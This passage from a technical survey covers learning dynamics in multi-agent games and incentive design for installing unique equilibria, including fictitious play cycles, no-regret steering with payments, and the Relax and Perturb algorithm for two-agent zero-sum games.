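The non-equilibrium solution is r ≈ 0.618 and m ≈ 0.191. Each stage lasts about 1.62 times as long as the one before, and every agent's record keeps moving back and forth between 19% and 81%.

In each round of the cycle, two of the three agents earn 1, for a total of 2, compared with 1.5 at the equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a family of similar games in which the cycle's payoffs exceed the equilibrium's by an arbitrarily large amount.

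*Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) studies games in which each agent's payoffs vary randomly from round to round. With two agents and two actions each, the records almost surely converge if the perturbed game has a finite number of equilibria and the noise meets some technical conditions. In Jordan's game, they almost surely do not converge over a broad range of payoffs when the noise is modest.

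### Other ring games cycle too

Resizing the slopes in a ring game has no effect on fictitious play, because a best response depends only on the sign of the slope. Changing the targets doesn't remove the cycle either, as another of Biggar and Papadimitriou's results implies. Their graph has an arrow from one pure joint action to another whenever a single agent can make the switch without lowering its payoff. A cycle longer than four steps with no arrow leading out of it attracts play from a whole region of starting points, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. This holds for the continuous-time version of fictitious play and for the replicator dynamic, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average.

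Every ring game with three or more agents and a unique equilibrium has such a cycle. At any pure joint action, an odd number of agents would gain by switching. When one of them switches, it has no incentive to switch back, and the only other agent whose incentive changes is the one before it in the ring. So if exactly one agent would gain by switching, its move leaves exactly one other agent that would. The switches go around the ring twice before the joint actions repeat, giving a cycle of 2n joint actions that no agent can gain by leaving. For the target (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) with slopes (1, 1, −1), the cycle consists of the six joint actions at which only one agent gains by switching.

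The replicator dynamic also shows why two agents differ from three. Close to the target, agent i's deviation d_i = x_i − t_i changes at the rate

c_i d_{i+1}, where c_i = t_i(1 − t_i)g_i.

The eigenvalues λ of this system determine whether deviations grow or shrink, and they satisfy λⁿ = c_1 × … × c_n. This product is negative when the equilibrium is unique. With two agents, both eigenvalues are then purely imaginary, and the strategies circle the equilibrium. With three or more, at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, so the strategies spiral away from the equilibrium.

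### When agents do not know each other's payoffs

Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic belong to a large class of learning rules that cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, as Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. In these "uncoupled" rules, an agent's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. The result holds even if the agents are not rational and do not try to increase their payoffs.

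The theorem covers deterministic, smooth, continuous-time rules that depend only on the current strategies. If the equilibrium must attract nearby play at an exponential rate, no uncoupled rule of this kind leads to the equilibrium in every game close to Jordan's, however narrowly one defines "close".

The proof compares Jordan's game with slightly altered versions. For any y near 1/2, a small change to agent 3's payoffs alone moves the equilibrium to the point where agent 1 plays its first action with probability y and the other two still mix evenly. A successful rule must leave agent 1 at rest there. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule cannot depend on agent 3's, so agent 1 must also be at rest there in Jordan's game. Near the equilibrium, then, agent 1's movement does not depend on its own probability, and the same is true of the other agents. The matrix of derivatives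 of the agents' movements therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, as they would need to for the equilibrium to attract nearby play.

Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in some families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell's examples include two-agent zero-sum games, where each agent can infer the other's payoffs from its own. Rules that use everyone's payoffs can also work, because agents could compute the equilibrium and move towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) consider rules that involve chance, such as picking strategies at random until the agents reach an equilibrium and then stopping. Even this is not simple, because no agent can tell on its own whether the others are also satisfied with their strategies.

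A designer could therefore try publishing the whole payoff table, an approach that experiments with people give some support. Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) had people play three-person matching pennies with full knowledge of the payoffs and could not reject the hypothesis that they played the mixed equilibrium, though this is weaker than showing that they did. In *Learning to Be Unpredictable*, Mukherji and Runkle (2000) varied the information and found that players achieved the equilibrium mix when they knew everyone's payoffs, but not when their payoff information was incomplete, even when they could in principle have inferred the rest.

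### Average play and the strategies in use

Many of the positive results about learning concern averages over time. An agent's regret is the total payoff its best single action would have earned over all past rounds, minus the total payoff it actually received. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per round tends to zero.

In a two-agent zero-sum game, if each agent's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. As ε approaches zero, the average strategies approach the set of equilibria, and if there is only one equilibrium, they converge to it.

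*Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* points out that agents' period-by-period strategies often cycle in a way that pulls their averages to equilibrium, while the strategies themselves never approach it. Correct averages may be enough for a designer who wants to spread traffic over several roads, but not for one who wants unpredictable play. An agent that repeats heads for a hundred rounds and then tails for a hundred has the right average but is easy to anticipate.

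Outside zero-sum games, the averages can also fail to settle. In Jordan's cycle they never do, even though the agents have no regret, meaning that each earns in the long run just what its best single action would have earned. When agent 3's record falls through 1/2, for example, the best single actions would have earned the three agents averages of 0.81, 0.50 and 0.69, which add up to the 2 they actually receive per round. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) links the best-response dynamics to time averages of the replicator dynamic, which follow the same six-sided path in Jordan's game.

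Two agents can also have this problem if their interests are not opposed. In 1964 Shapley constructed a game with three actions per agent in which fictitious play does not reach the only equilibrium. *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* shows that multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule that shifts probability towards actions that have earned high payoffs, also fails in this game, with the agents' cumulative play drifting away from the equilibrium.

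In 2020, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved a more general negative result about the strategies agents use at each moment. They studied follow-the-regularized-leader rules in continuous time, under which an agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays a smoothed best response to the totals. The replicator dynamic is one such rule. If all agents use these rules, only a strict equilibrium can be stable and attract all nearby play, so a mixed equilibrium never can, however many agents there are.

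When the target is fully mixed and each agent has two actions, an agent's strategy depends on the difference between its two running totals, and this difference changes at a rate that depends only on what the other agents do. A flow in which no coordinate's rate of change depends on that coordinate preserves volume, so it cannot shrink a whole region around the target to a point. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that volume is conserved throughout the family. This conservation has the same origin as the indifference conditions, which also leave out an agent's own probabilities.

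The result need not hold for agents that forget or make mistakes. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* considers two agents that best-respond with some random noise. It proves that a mixed equilibrium attracts nearby play under every such rule exactly when the game can be made zero-sum by rescaling payoffs and adding terms that don't affect incentives. Play then settles near the target rather than exactly at it, because the noise shifts the equilibrium slightly.

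The weighted matching game described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because no rescaling makes Row's rewards and Column's losses cancel. Some noisy learners will therefore move away from its only equilibrium. A designer with two learning agents would do better with a zero-sum game that has the same unique equilibrium. Such a game always exists if both agents mix over the same number of actions in that equilibrium.

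### A unique equilibrium whose actions all disappear

In the examples so far, the agents keep using the target's actions. In *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Viossat (2012) constructs two-agent games in which they end up using none of them. In one of these games, both agents choose from the same six actions. The table gives the payoff of each row's action against each column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
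|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **3** | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **4** | −4 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| **5** | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| **6** | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

Actions 1 to 3 and actions 4 to 6 each form a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more than a win adds. In the only equilibrium, both agents mix evenly over actions 1 to 3. An even mix over actions 4 to 6 is not an equilibrium, because it earns −4/3 against itself, while actions 1 to 3 would earn −1 against it.

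Viossat models a large population whose members meet in pairs. At each moment, a small fraction of them switch to a best response to the current mix. Starting near the equilibrium, the population cycles through actions 1, 2 and 3 in ever wider swings, because losses are larger than gains. The swings approach a point where the shares of these actions are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. At that point, action 4 earns 11/13 and actions 1 to 3 earn at most 0, so people soon start switching to action 4. The best response to action 4 is 5, to 5 is 6, and to 6 is 4. The population never returns to actions 1 to 3, and their shares shrink to zero. This happens from almost every starting point.

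Averaging play over time does not recover the target equilibrium here, because the actions it uses vanish altogether. The equilibrium is regular, so it stays unique after small changes in payoffs, and Viossat proves that these actions are still eliminated after small symmetric changes. For the replicator dynamic, however, the proof covers one specific game with seven actions, and Viossat conjectures that nearby games behave the same way. The results concern a single population playing a symmetric game, and their extension to separate populations is also a conjecture.

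### Paying learners during play

A designer can also keep intervening during play. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches agents play the same game for T rounds and may add payments after each one. Payments cannot be negative, and the game's own payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator knows only that the agents' total regret, with payments included, stays below some bound R(T) that grows more slowly than T. The mediator aims to make play approach a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round falls to zero.

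For a pure target in a one-shot game, an agent that plays its target action receives a small bonus α, plus 1 more if some other agent deviates.

When the others comply, the target action is already a best response, and the bonus makes it strictly best. When someone deviates, the extra 1 outweighs anything the agent could gain from another action. The target action is therefore better than any other by at least α whatever the others do, so an agent with little regret can't keep choosing other actions for long. As the agents learn to comply, the larger payment rarely has to be made.

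A smaller α lowers the payments but gives the agents less reason to comply. With ε = 4nR(T)/T, Zhang and colleagues set α to √ε, which keeps both the average payment and the distance from the target below 2√ε. For typical learning rules, R(T) grows like √T, so the average payment falls like T^(−1/4) and the bound on the total grows like T^(3/4). Playing 16 times as many rounds halves the average payment but multiplies the bound on the total by 8. The total must grow without limit, because agents can wait until a fixed budget runs out and then stay at some other equilibrium without regret.

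In a one-shot game, the mediator only needs to see the actions. Games with several steps are harder, because an agent's strategy includes choices at points that play never reaches. If the mediator can observe complete strategies, the same rates hold with a fixed cap on each payment. If it sees only the moves actually made, no fixed cap works for all games. For that case, Zhang and colleagues let the cap grow like T^(1/8), and the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8).

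These guarantees do not extend to mixed targets. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each earn 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't, and the mediator wants them to play the mixed equilibrium. If the game with payments has a pure equilibrium, the agents may play it. To remove every pure equilibrium, the mediator must offer more than 2 in both cells where the actions differ. The agents then either match, which the mediator doesn't want, or collect large payments. The original game has three equilibria, so the proof does not rule out that payments could steer agents to a mixed equilibrium in a game where it is the only equilibrium.

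The method used for pure targets fails when the target is fully mixed. It relies on large payments in cells that play reaches less and less often, but under a fully mixed target, play keeps reaching every cell. A fixed payment schedule is therefore cheap only if every payment is small, and small payments don't stop the cycling in Jordan's game.

Payments that respond to the agents' current probabilities can do better, at least for a known learning rule. Suppose the agents in Jordan's game follow the replicator dynamic, and the designer pays each one k|x_i − 1/2| for whichever action it is using too little. The system's eigenvalues then have real parts of (1 − k)/4 and −(2 + k)/4. Both are negative when k is above 1, so play that starts near the target converges to it, and the payments shrink toward zero along the way. This works because each agent's incentives now depend on its own probability,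 which is impossible with a fixed payoff table. However, the designer has to observe probabilities instead of single actions, and the result may not hold for other no-regret rules.

Zhang and colleagues handle mixed targets by letting the mediator give advice. In each round, the mediator draws an action for each agent from the target, privately tells each agent which action to play, and pays for obedience under the same rule as before. If the target is a Nash equilibrium, an agent that expects the others to obey loses nothing by obeying, so the small bonus is again enough. Obeying is a pure equilibrium of the larger game that includes the advice, and the earlier guarantees apply with somewhat larger constants.

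The mediator now does the randomizing, and it needs a private channel to every agent in every round. The method can also steer agents to any correlated equilibrium, so the mixed target no longer has to be the game's only equilibrium.

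## The 2024 algorithm for two-agent zero-sum games and where it fails with more agents

In 2024, Wu and colleagues showed how a designer can make a stochastic target policy the only equilibrium of a two-agent zero-sum game at almost the lowest possible cost. Their method combines an exact test for uniqueness with an algorithm that searches the games that pass it. Both depend on properties of two-agent zero-sum games that are lost with general-sum payoffs or more than two agents.

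### An exact test for uniqueness

In a two-agent zero-sum game, a single table R describes the payoffs. If Row plays action i and Column plays action j, Row receives R_ij and Column loses the same amount. Let p and q be the target strategies of Row and Column, and let v be Row's expected payoff when they play these strategies. Then (p, q) is the only equilibrium exactly when R meets three conditions.

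1. Every action in Row's support earns v against q, and every action in Column's support costs Column v against p.
2. Every other action of Row's earns strictly less than v against q, and every other action of Column's costs it strictly more than v against p.
3. The following matrix is invertible: the part of R that covers the two supports, with a column of −1s added on the right, a row of 1s added underneath and a 0 in the corner.

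The first two conditions are indifference and quasi-strictness. The matrix comes from a system of linear equations whose unknowns are Column's probabilities s_j and Row's payoff w:

Σ_j R_ij s_j − w = 0 for every action i in Row's support, and Σ_j s_j = 1.

If the matrix is invertible, q and v are the only solution to this system. An invertible matrix must be square, so the test requires the supports to have equal size.

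Suppose each agent has two actions, and R has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. The determinant of the matrix is a − b − c + d, which is 4 for matching pennies and 12 for the simplified two-finger Morra. This determinant is also the slope of Row's advantage from its first action. Column's slope is the negative of Row's, so the product of the two slopes is minus the square of the determinant. By the sign rule for ring games, the target is the only equilibrium unless the determinant is zero.

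### Swapping strategies between equilibria

To prove that the test is sufficient, suppose the target (p, q) passes it and (r, s) is any equilibrium of the same game. Because the game is zero-sum and has two agents, (r, q) and (p, s) are also equilibria. Row earns at most v from (r, q), because p is a best reply to q. Row earns at least as much from (r, q) as from (r, s), because Column cannot gain by switching from s to q against r, and Column's gain is Row's loss. Row therefore earns at most v from (r, s). Exchanging the roles of the two equilibria shows that Row also earns at least v from (r, s). All four combinations therefore give Row exactly v, and neither agent can gain by deviating from any of them.

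Wu and colleagues use this swap twice. If r included an action outside Row's target support, that action would earn less than v against q, so (r, q) would give Row less than v, which is impossible because (r, q) is an equilibrium. Similarly, s uses only actions in Column's target support. Since (p, s) is also an equilibrium and p uses every action in Row's target support, all of those actions must earn v against s. So s solves the linear system above, whose only solution is q. The same argument with the roles reversed gives r = p.

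The battle of the sexes shows what goes wrong without the zero-sum property. If Row plays its strategy from the opera equilibrium and Column plays its strategy from the football equilibrium, they end up at different events. The game's mixed equilibrium meets the first two conditions, and the matrices built from the two agents' payoff tables both have determinant 3. The mixed equilibrium therefore passes every part of the test, even though the game has two other equilibria.

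The proof that the conditions are necessary starts from Goldman and Tucker's theorem that every two-agent zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which each agent uses all its best replies. So if the game has only one equilibrium, unused actions must be strictly worse than the used ones. Now suppose the matrix is not invertible. Then, possibly after exchanging the agents' roles, some nonzero list of changes to Column's probabilities adds up to zero and leaves the payoffs of all Row's supported actions equal. Column can make a small multiple of these changes to reach a second equilibrium, as in the earlier argument about supports of unequal size.

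This half of the proof also works for two-agent general-sum games, since a unique equilibrium is quasi-strict there too. In those games, a designer can use the test to reject a candidate but not to approve one.

### Relaxing the problem and perturbing the answer

The first condition of the test is linear in R and v. The second is almost linear, but because it uses strict inequalities, a minimum-cost game may not exist. Invertibility is nonlinear and hard to impose directly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Relax and Perturb, handles both problems with two small positive margins, ι and λ.

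1. Ignore invertibility and find the cheapest table R′ that meets the other conditions. Row's unused actions must earn at most v − ι, and Column's must cost it at least v + ι. All payoffs must lie between −b + λ and b − λ, and v must lie in the range the designer has chosen.
2. Draw a random number ε uniformly between −λ and λ.
3. Add ε times a special game, extended rock-paper-scissors, to R′.

If R′ already passes the invertibility test, the designer can skip the last two steps. When the cost is the sum of absolute changes, the first step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

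The target is the only equilibrium of extended rock-paper-scissors. The k actions in each support are numbered from 0 to k − 1. Row's action i loses to Column's action i + 1 and beats Column's action i + 2, with indices taken modulo k. The winner's payoff is c/(p_i q_j), where the constant c keeps every payoff between −1 and 1. Each supported action earns 1 against an unused one, and two unused actions give 0. For example, if both agents' targets are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, Row's payoffs are as follows.

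| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Row: 2** | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| **Row: 3** | −2/3 | 1 | 0 |

Against Column's target, each of Row's actions has an expected payoff of 0, so adding a multiple of this game to R′ changes neither the value nor the indifference conditions. The determinant becomes a polynomial in ε of degree k − 1. Its leading coefficient is the determinant for extended rock-paper-scissors, which is not zero, so at most k − 1 values of ε make the matrix singular. A random draw of ε avoids these values with probability 1.

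The published guarantee has one gap. In extended rock-paper-scissors, Row's unused actions earn −1 against the target, so a negative ε makes them more attractive by up to λ. If λ is larger than ι, this can cancel the margin from the first step. A designer whose target leaves actions unused should therefore choose λ no larger than ι, or draw only positive ε.

### A worked example: two-finger Morra

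In the full version of two-finger Morra, each player shows one or two fingers while guessing how many the other will show. If exactly one player guesses correctly, that player wins the total number of fingers shown. In the table, "1, guess 2" means showing one finger and guessing two.

| | Column: 1, guess 1 | Column: 1, guess 2 | Column: 2, guess 1 | Column: 2, guess 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1, guess 1** | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
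| **Row: 1, guess 2** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row: 2, guess 1** | 3 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| **Row: 2, guess 2** | 0 | −3 | 4 | 0 |

This game has infinitely many equilibria, in which each player uses only the second and third actions and plays the second with any probability from 4/7 to 3/5. Wu and colleagues wanted both players to mix evenly over all four actions instead. For an even mix to be an equilibrium, the four rows must have the same total, and so must the four columns. The row totals are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the changes to the payoffs must add up to at least 4. The algorithm achieves this minimum by lowering two of the zeros to −2, which gives the game a value of −1/4.

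Suppose the designer also wants the game to be fair, with a value of 0. The relaxed program can again find a solution that changes the payoffs by a total of 4: the 2 becomes 3, the −2 becomes −3, the −4 becomes −3 and the 4 becomes 3. Each row and column then adds up to 0. But if Column plays its first and last actions half the time each, all of Row's actions still earn 0, so the even mix is not the only equilibrium. The matrix is singular, so the designer needs the perturbation.

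Adding ε times extended rock-paper-scissors makes the matrix invertible unless ε is −3, 0 or 3. With ε = 0.01, the even mix is the only equilibrium and the total cost is 4.04.

Such a small perturbation leaves the target sensitive to small payoff errors. If Row's second action always pays 0.005 more than intended, Column's equilibrium probabilities move from 1/4 each to roughly 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. A larger ε would make the target more robust but require larger changes to the payoffs.

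### Guarantees and experiments

Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable game exists exactly when the supports have equal size and the designer's range for the value includes some number strictly between −b and b. If the margins are small enough to allow such a value, the relaxed program has a solution. The cost of the final game approaches the minimum as both margins shrink to zero. When the cost is the sum of absolute changes, or any other piecewise linear function, it exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the larger margin.

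In a test with four actions per agent, the cost had stabilized by the time the margins reached 0.0001. The perturbation limit λ generally affected the cost more than ι did.

The algorithm's changes can be simple, as a five-action variant of rock-paper-scissors shows. Fire beats rock, paper and scissors but loses to water, and water loses to the other three. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses fire and water with probability 1/3 each and the other actions with probability 1/9 each. Against an even mix of all five actions, fire would win three times for every loss. To make the even mix the only equilibrium, the algorithm triples the stake when fire meets water, so that one loss cancels three wins. This changes the payoffs by a total of 4 across two cells of the table. Switching to rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, a well-known five-action game whose equilibrium is the same even mix,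 would change them by a total of 8.

Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random games with between 2 and 512 actions per agent. The targets used one action, half of the actions or all of them. With 512 actions per agent, the table has 262,144 payoffs, and the algorithm took roughly ten seconds on a laptop.

### Games with several steps

In a Markov game, the payoff table of the one-step game for state s at step h is

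Q_h(s) = R_h(s) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s) v_{h+1}(s′),

where P_h(s′ | s) gives the probability of moving to state s′ for each joint action. The value of a later state usually depends on its rewards in a complicated way, because the agents' equilibrium strategies change when the rewards change. Here the designer has already fixed those strategies. The value v_{h+1}(s′) is simply what every supported action in state s′ must earn, so it can enter the program as one more unknown, and all the constraints stay linear.

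Extended rock-paper-scissors has value 0, so perturbing the rewards in a later state does not change that state's value or affect earlier states. The designer therefore solves one relaxed program for the whole game and then perturbs the rewards in each state at each step. For a game with H steps, a solution exists exactly when the two agents' target supports are the same size in every state at every step and the chosen range for the value includes some number strictly between −Hb and Hb. Wu and colleagues tested this version on random games with ten states, two actions per agent and up to 512 steps.

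The paper also suggests a shortcut for designers who have no requirement on the game's value, if the cost is a sum over states and steps. The designer can solve a small program for each state, working backwards from the last step. This is faster, but the total cost can be higher. Suppose ten states at the first step each need one payoff lowered by x, and the joint actions with those payoffs all lead to the same later state. If lowering one reward in the later state reduces its value by x, the full program can repair all ten states with that single change. Working backwards leaves the later state unchanged if it needs no repair of its own, and then has to repair the ten states separately.

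The method guarantees a unique *Markov perfect* equilibrium. Treated as a single one-shot game, the whole game may have other Nash equilibria, in which agents plan to behave differently in states that play never reaches.

### More agents mean exponentially more payoffs

The first step of Relax and Perturb is the easiest to extend to more agents, because the indifference conditions at the target remain linear in the payoffs. In a general-sum game, each agent's conditions involve only its own payoffs, so the relaxed program splits into one program per agent.

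These programs quickly become very large as agents are added. A game with n agents has n × |A_1| × … × |A_n| payoffs, where |A_i| is agent i's number of actions. Twenty agents with two actions each have 20 × 2²⁰ payoffs, or about 21 million, 80 times as many as in Wu and colleagues' largest one-step test. Han and colleagues note that a designer who works with the full payoff table cannot avoid running time exponential in the number of agents.

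The one-time cost can also grow exponentially. Suppose all 20 agents should mix evenly between two actions, and one agent's first action has an average advantage of 0.01. Each joint action of the other 19 agents has probability 1/524,288, so changing one payoff by 1 shifts the average by only that much. To remove the advantage, the designer must change payoffs by a total of at least 5,243, however the changes are spread. The forever cost avoids this problem because it weights each change by the probability that the agents play that joint action. Lowering every payoff of the first action by 0.01 adds only 0.005 per round to the forever cost.

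### An invertible matrix only rules out nearby equilibria

With two agents, the indifference equations are linear, so the matrix in the test describes them everywhere. With three agents, invertibility of the corresponding matrix of derivatives only rules out other solutions close to the target. The matrix is invertible in the earlier variant of the three-agent ring game, even though that game also has a strict equilibrium.

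The test also fails to detect equilibria that use none of the target's actions. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, and the target is for both to play the first. An agent that switches alone earns 0 instead of 1. The supports have one action each, so the matrix has determinant 1 whatever the payoffs are. The target therefore passes the test, but there is another equilibrium in which both agents play the second action. In a zero-sum game, the swapping argument would rule out this second equilibrium.

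### Zero-sum payoffs are no longer a restriction

Requiring the payoffs of three or more agents to add up to zero doesn't save the method, because this hardly restricts the designer. *Conservation Law of Utility and Equilibria in Non-Zero Sum Games* (2010) points out that any game becomes zero-sum if we add an agent that has a single action and receives whatever makes the payoffs add up to zero. In the battle of the sexes, this agent would lose 3 when the other two meet and 0 when they do not. Adding it doesn't change the others' incentives, so the game still has three equilibria. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) uses a similar construction in which the extra agent has a choice, but its choice doesn't affect what the others choose.

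A zero-sum game with three active agents can have the same problem. One example starts from the ring game with targets (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) and slopes (1, 1, 1), where each agent's second action pays 0. Each agent's new payoff is its original payoff minus another agent's original payoff: agent 2's for agent 1, agent 3's for agent 2, and agent 1's for agent 3. The new payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Each agent's incentives are unchanged because the amount subtracted from its payoff does not depend on its own action.

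The new game therefore has the same three equilibria as the original. In one, all three agents play their first actions and receive 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. In another, they all play their second actions and each receive 0, so the equilibria give different payoffs. Combining strategies from different equilibria also doesn't always produce an equilibrium. If agent 1 plays its second action while the others play their first, it gains 0.4 by switching.

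A third agent makes this possible because it can be given any payoff that depends only on the other two agents' actions without changing its own incentives. With only two agents, balancing Row's payoff would change Column's payoff by an amount that depends on Column's own action, which would alter Column's incentives.

Agents cannot always swap strategies between equilibria, even in zero-sum polymatrix games, where each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-agent games with the others. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows that agents' payoffs can also differ from one equilibrium to another, although linear programming finds equilibria efficiently.

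*The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) notes that finding even one equilibrium is PPAD-hard in unrestricted three-agent zero-sum games, as it is in two-agent general-sum games. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. A designer already knows one equilibrium, the target, but still has to rule out others, which in three-agent zero-sum games can be as hard as solving general polynomial systems.

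### Why relaxing and perturbing fails

In a two-agent zero-sum game, dropping the invertibility condition admits only a very small set of unsuitable games. With two actions each and a fully mixed target, the slopes are g and −g, and the game is unsuitable only when g = 0. If the relaxed program returns such a game, almost any small change fixes it.

In a two-agent general-sum game, the slopes g_1 and g_2 can vary independently. The target is the only equilibrium if they have opposite signs, which holds for only half of the possible combinations. The relaxed program can therefore return a game well inside the other half, where a small change to the payoffs can't make the target the only equilibrium.

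If the original game is the battle of the sexes and the target is its mixed equilibrium, the relaxed program returns the game unchanged, at a cost of 0. Both slopes are 3 and stay positive after a small perturbation, so the game keeps all three equilibria. To make the target unique, the designer has to reverse one agent's slope. Row gains 2 from choosing the opera if Column goes there and loses 1 if Column goes to the football. Reversing Row's slope means moving both numbers past zero, at a total cost of just over 3. Reversing Column's slope costs the same. The relaxed cost of 0 is therefore far below the true minimum, and shrinking the margins does not close the gap.

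A larger perturbation does not reliably fix the problem. In the zero-sum algorithm, the designer adds a multiple of a game whose only equilibrium is the target. In general-sum games, the resulting game can have several equilibria, as in the earlier examples of averaging two suitable ring games. This can happen even with two agents, so general-sum payoffs alone can make the method fail.

Suppose two three-agent ring games have the same target, one with slopes (−1, 1, 1) and the other with slopes (−1, −2, −1/2). The target is the only equilibrium of each game, but their sum, which has slopes (−2, −1, 1/2), also has other equilibria.

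The amount added matters in an awkward way. If the designer adds K times the second game to the first, the slopes become

(−1 − K, 1 − 2K, 1 − K/2).

The target is the only equilibrium when K is below 1/2 or above 2, but other equilibria exist when K is between 1/2 and 2. Adding a large enough multiple of a game with a unique regular equilibrium always works, because the original payoffs then amount to a small perturbation of the added game. But the designer has then largely replaced the original game, and the change to the payoffs may be far larger than the minimum needed.

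If the designer considers only ring games, they can avoid the problem efficiently. For each agent, the designer computes the lowest cost of a positive slope and of a negative slope, using a small margin to keep the slope away from zero, and picks the lower-cost sign. If this gives an odd number of negative slopes, the target is the only equilibrium. If not, the designer reverses the sign for the agent where this adds the least cost. This takes only two small linear programs per agent, although there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ suitable sign patterns.

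The method finds the lowest-cost ring game for the chosen margins, but a game outside this family may have a lower cost. For the original slopes (1, 1, 1) and targets (0.3, 0.6, 0.8), the method gives a cost of just over 2, compared with 1.62 for the non-ring game described earlier. Outside the family, the sign rule no longer identifies the suitable games, and no comparable list of linear programs is available.

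### What later papers have taken up

Wu and colleagues leave to future work general-sum games with many agents and games whose payoffs can take only certain values. They also mention designers who care only about which actions the agents use, or about only one agent's strategy. Such a designer has a set of acceptable targets rather than one.

Later papers extend parts of this work to any number of agents but change the target or the kind of equilibrium. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, note that the 2024 results apply only to zero-sum Markov games. They move to general-sum games but require strict equilibria, which excludes stochastic Nash targets. Han and colleagues study restricted payoff values. Because uniqueness is hard to determine without the zero-sum property, they give each agent a pure action that is best whatever the others do.

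Eshoa and Zomorrodi's *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* (2024) describes a method that excludes unwanted equilibria using mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such programs can express a choice between constraints, such as which agent should gain by leaving an unwanted joint policy. But the method considers only pure equilibria, which are finite in number, so a game that meets its constraints may still have mixed equilibria.

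*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* replaces Nash equilibria with correlated equilibria, partly because a game's Nash equilibria can form separate groups that appear or disappear as the payoffs change. None of these papers gives an algorithm that makes a stochastic target the only Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game with three or more agents at minimal cost.

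## Designing for pure, strict or correlated equilibria instead, 2003 to 2026

Several methods work for any number of agents because they target something easier to achieve than a unique stochastic Nash equilibrium. Some target a pure joint action. Others target a distribution that a mediator draws from on the agents' behalf, or allow many equilibria as long as all of them are satisfactory.

### Promising payments that rarely fall due

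*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), first presented at a conference in 2003, studies an interested party that can influence a game only by promising to pay agents after certain joint actions. It cannot fine anyone or change the game's rules. The party assumes only that no agent uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

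In their opening example, two agents choose between a fast service provider and a slow one, and sharing a provider halves its speed.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The party wants the agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whether agent 2 chooses the fast one (13 against 4) or the slow one (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whether agent 1 chooses the fast one (4 against 3) or the slow one (12 against 6). So agent 1 chooses the fast provider and agent 2 the slow one, and the party pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

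To install a pure joint action this way, the party must pay the sum, over all agents, of the most that each could gain by deviating alone. Promises for other joint actions can be as large as necessary, since the party never has to pay them. If the party wanted both agents to use the fast provider, each could gain 1 by switching, so the price would be 2. The price is zero exactly when the joint action is already a Nash equilibrium. Applying this rule doesn't require searching for equilibria, which is why *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) adopts it for transport incentives. When the party would accept any joint action from a larger set, deciding whether a given budget is enough becomes NP-hard, even with two agents.

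The provider game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent uses the fast provider with probability 4/5 and has an expected payoff of 3.6. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention it as fairer than giving one agent 6 and the other 4. But no payoff table can make a mix dominant. A mix is always a best reply only if all the actions in its support earn the same as each other, whatever the other agents do. Every other mix of those actions then earns the same too, so none of these mixes dominates the others. Strict dominance would even require the mix to earn more than each of the actions whose payoffs it averages, which is impossible.

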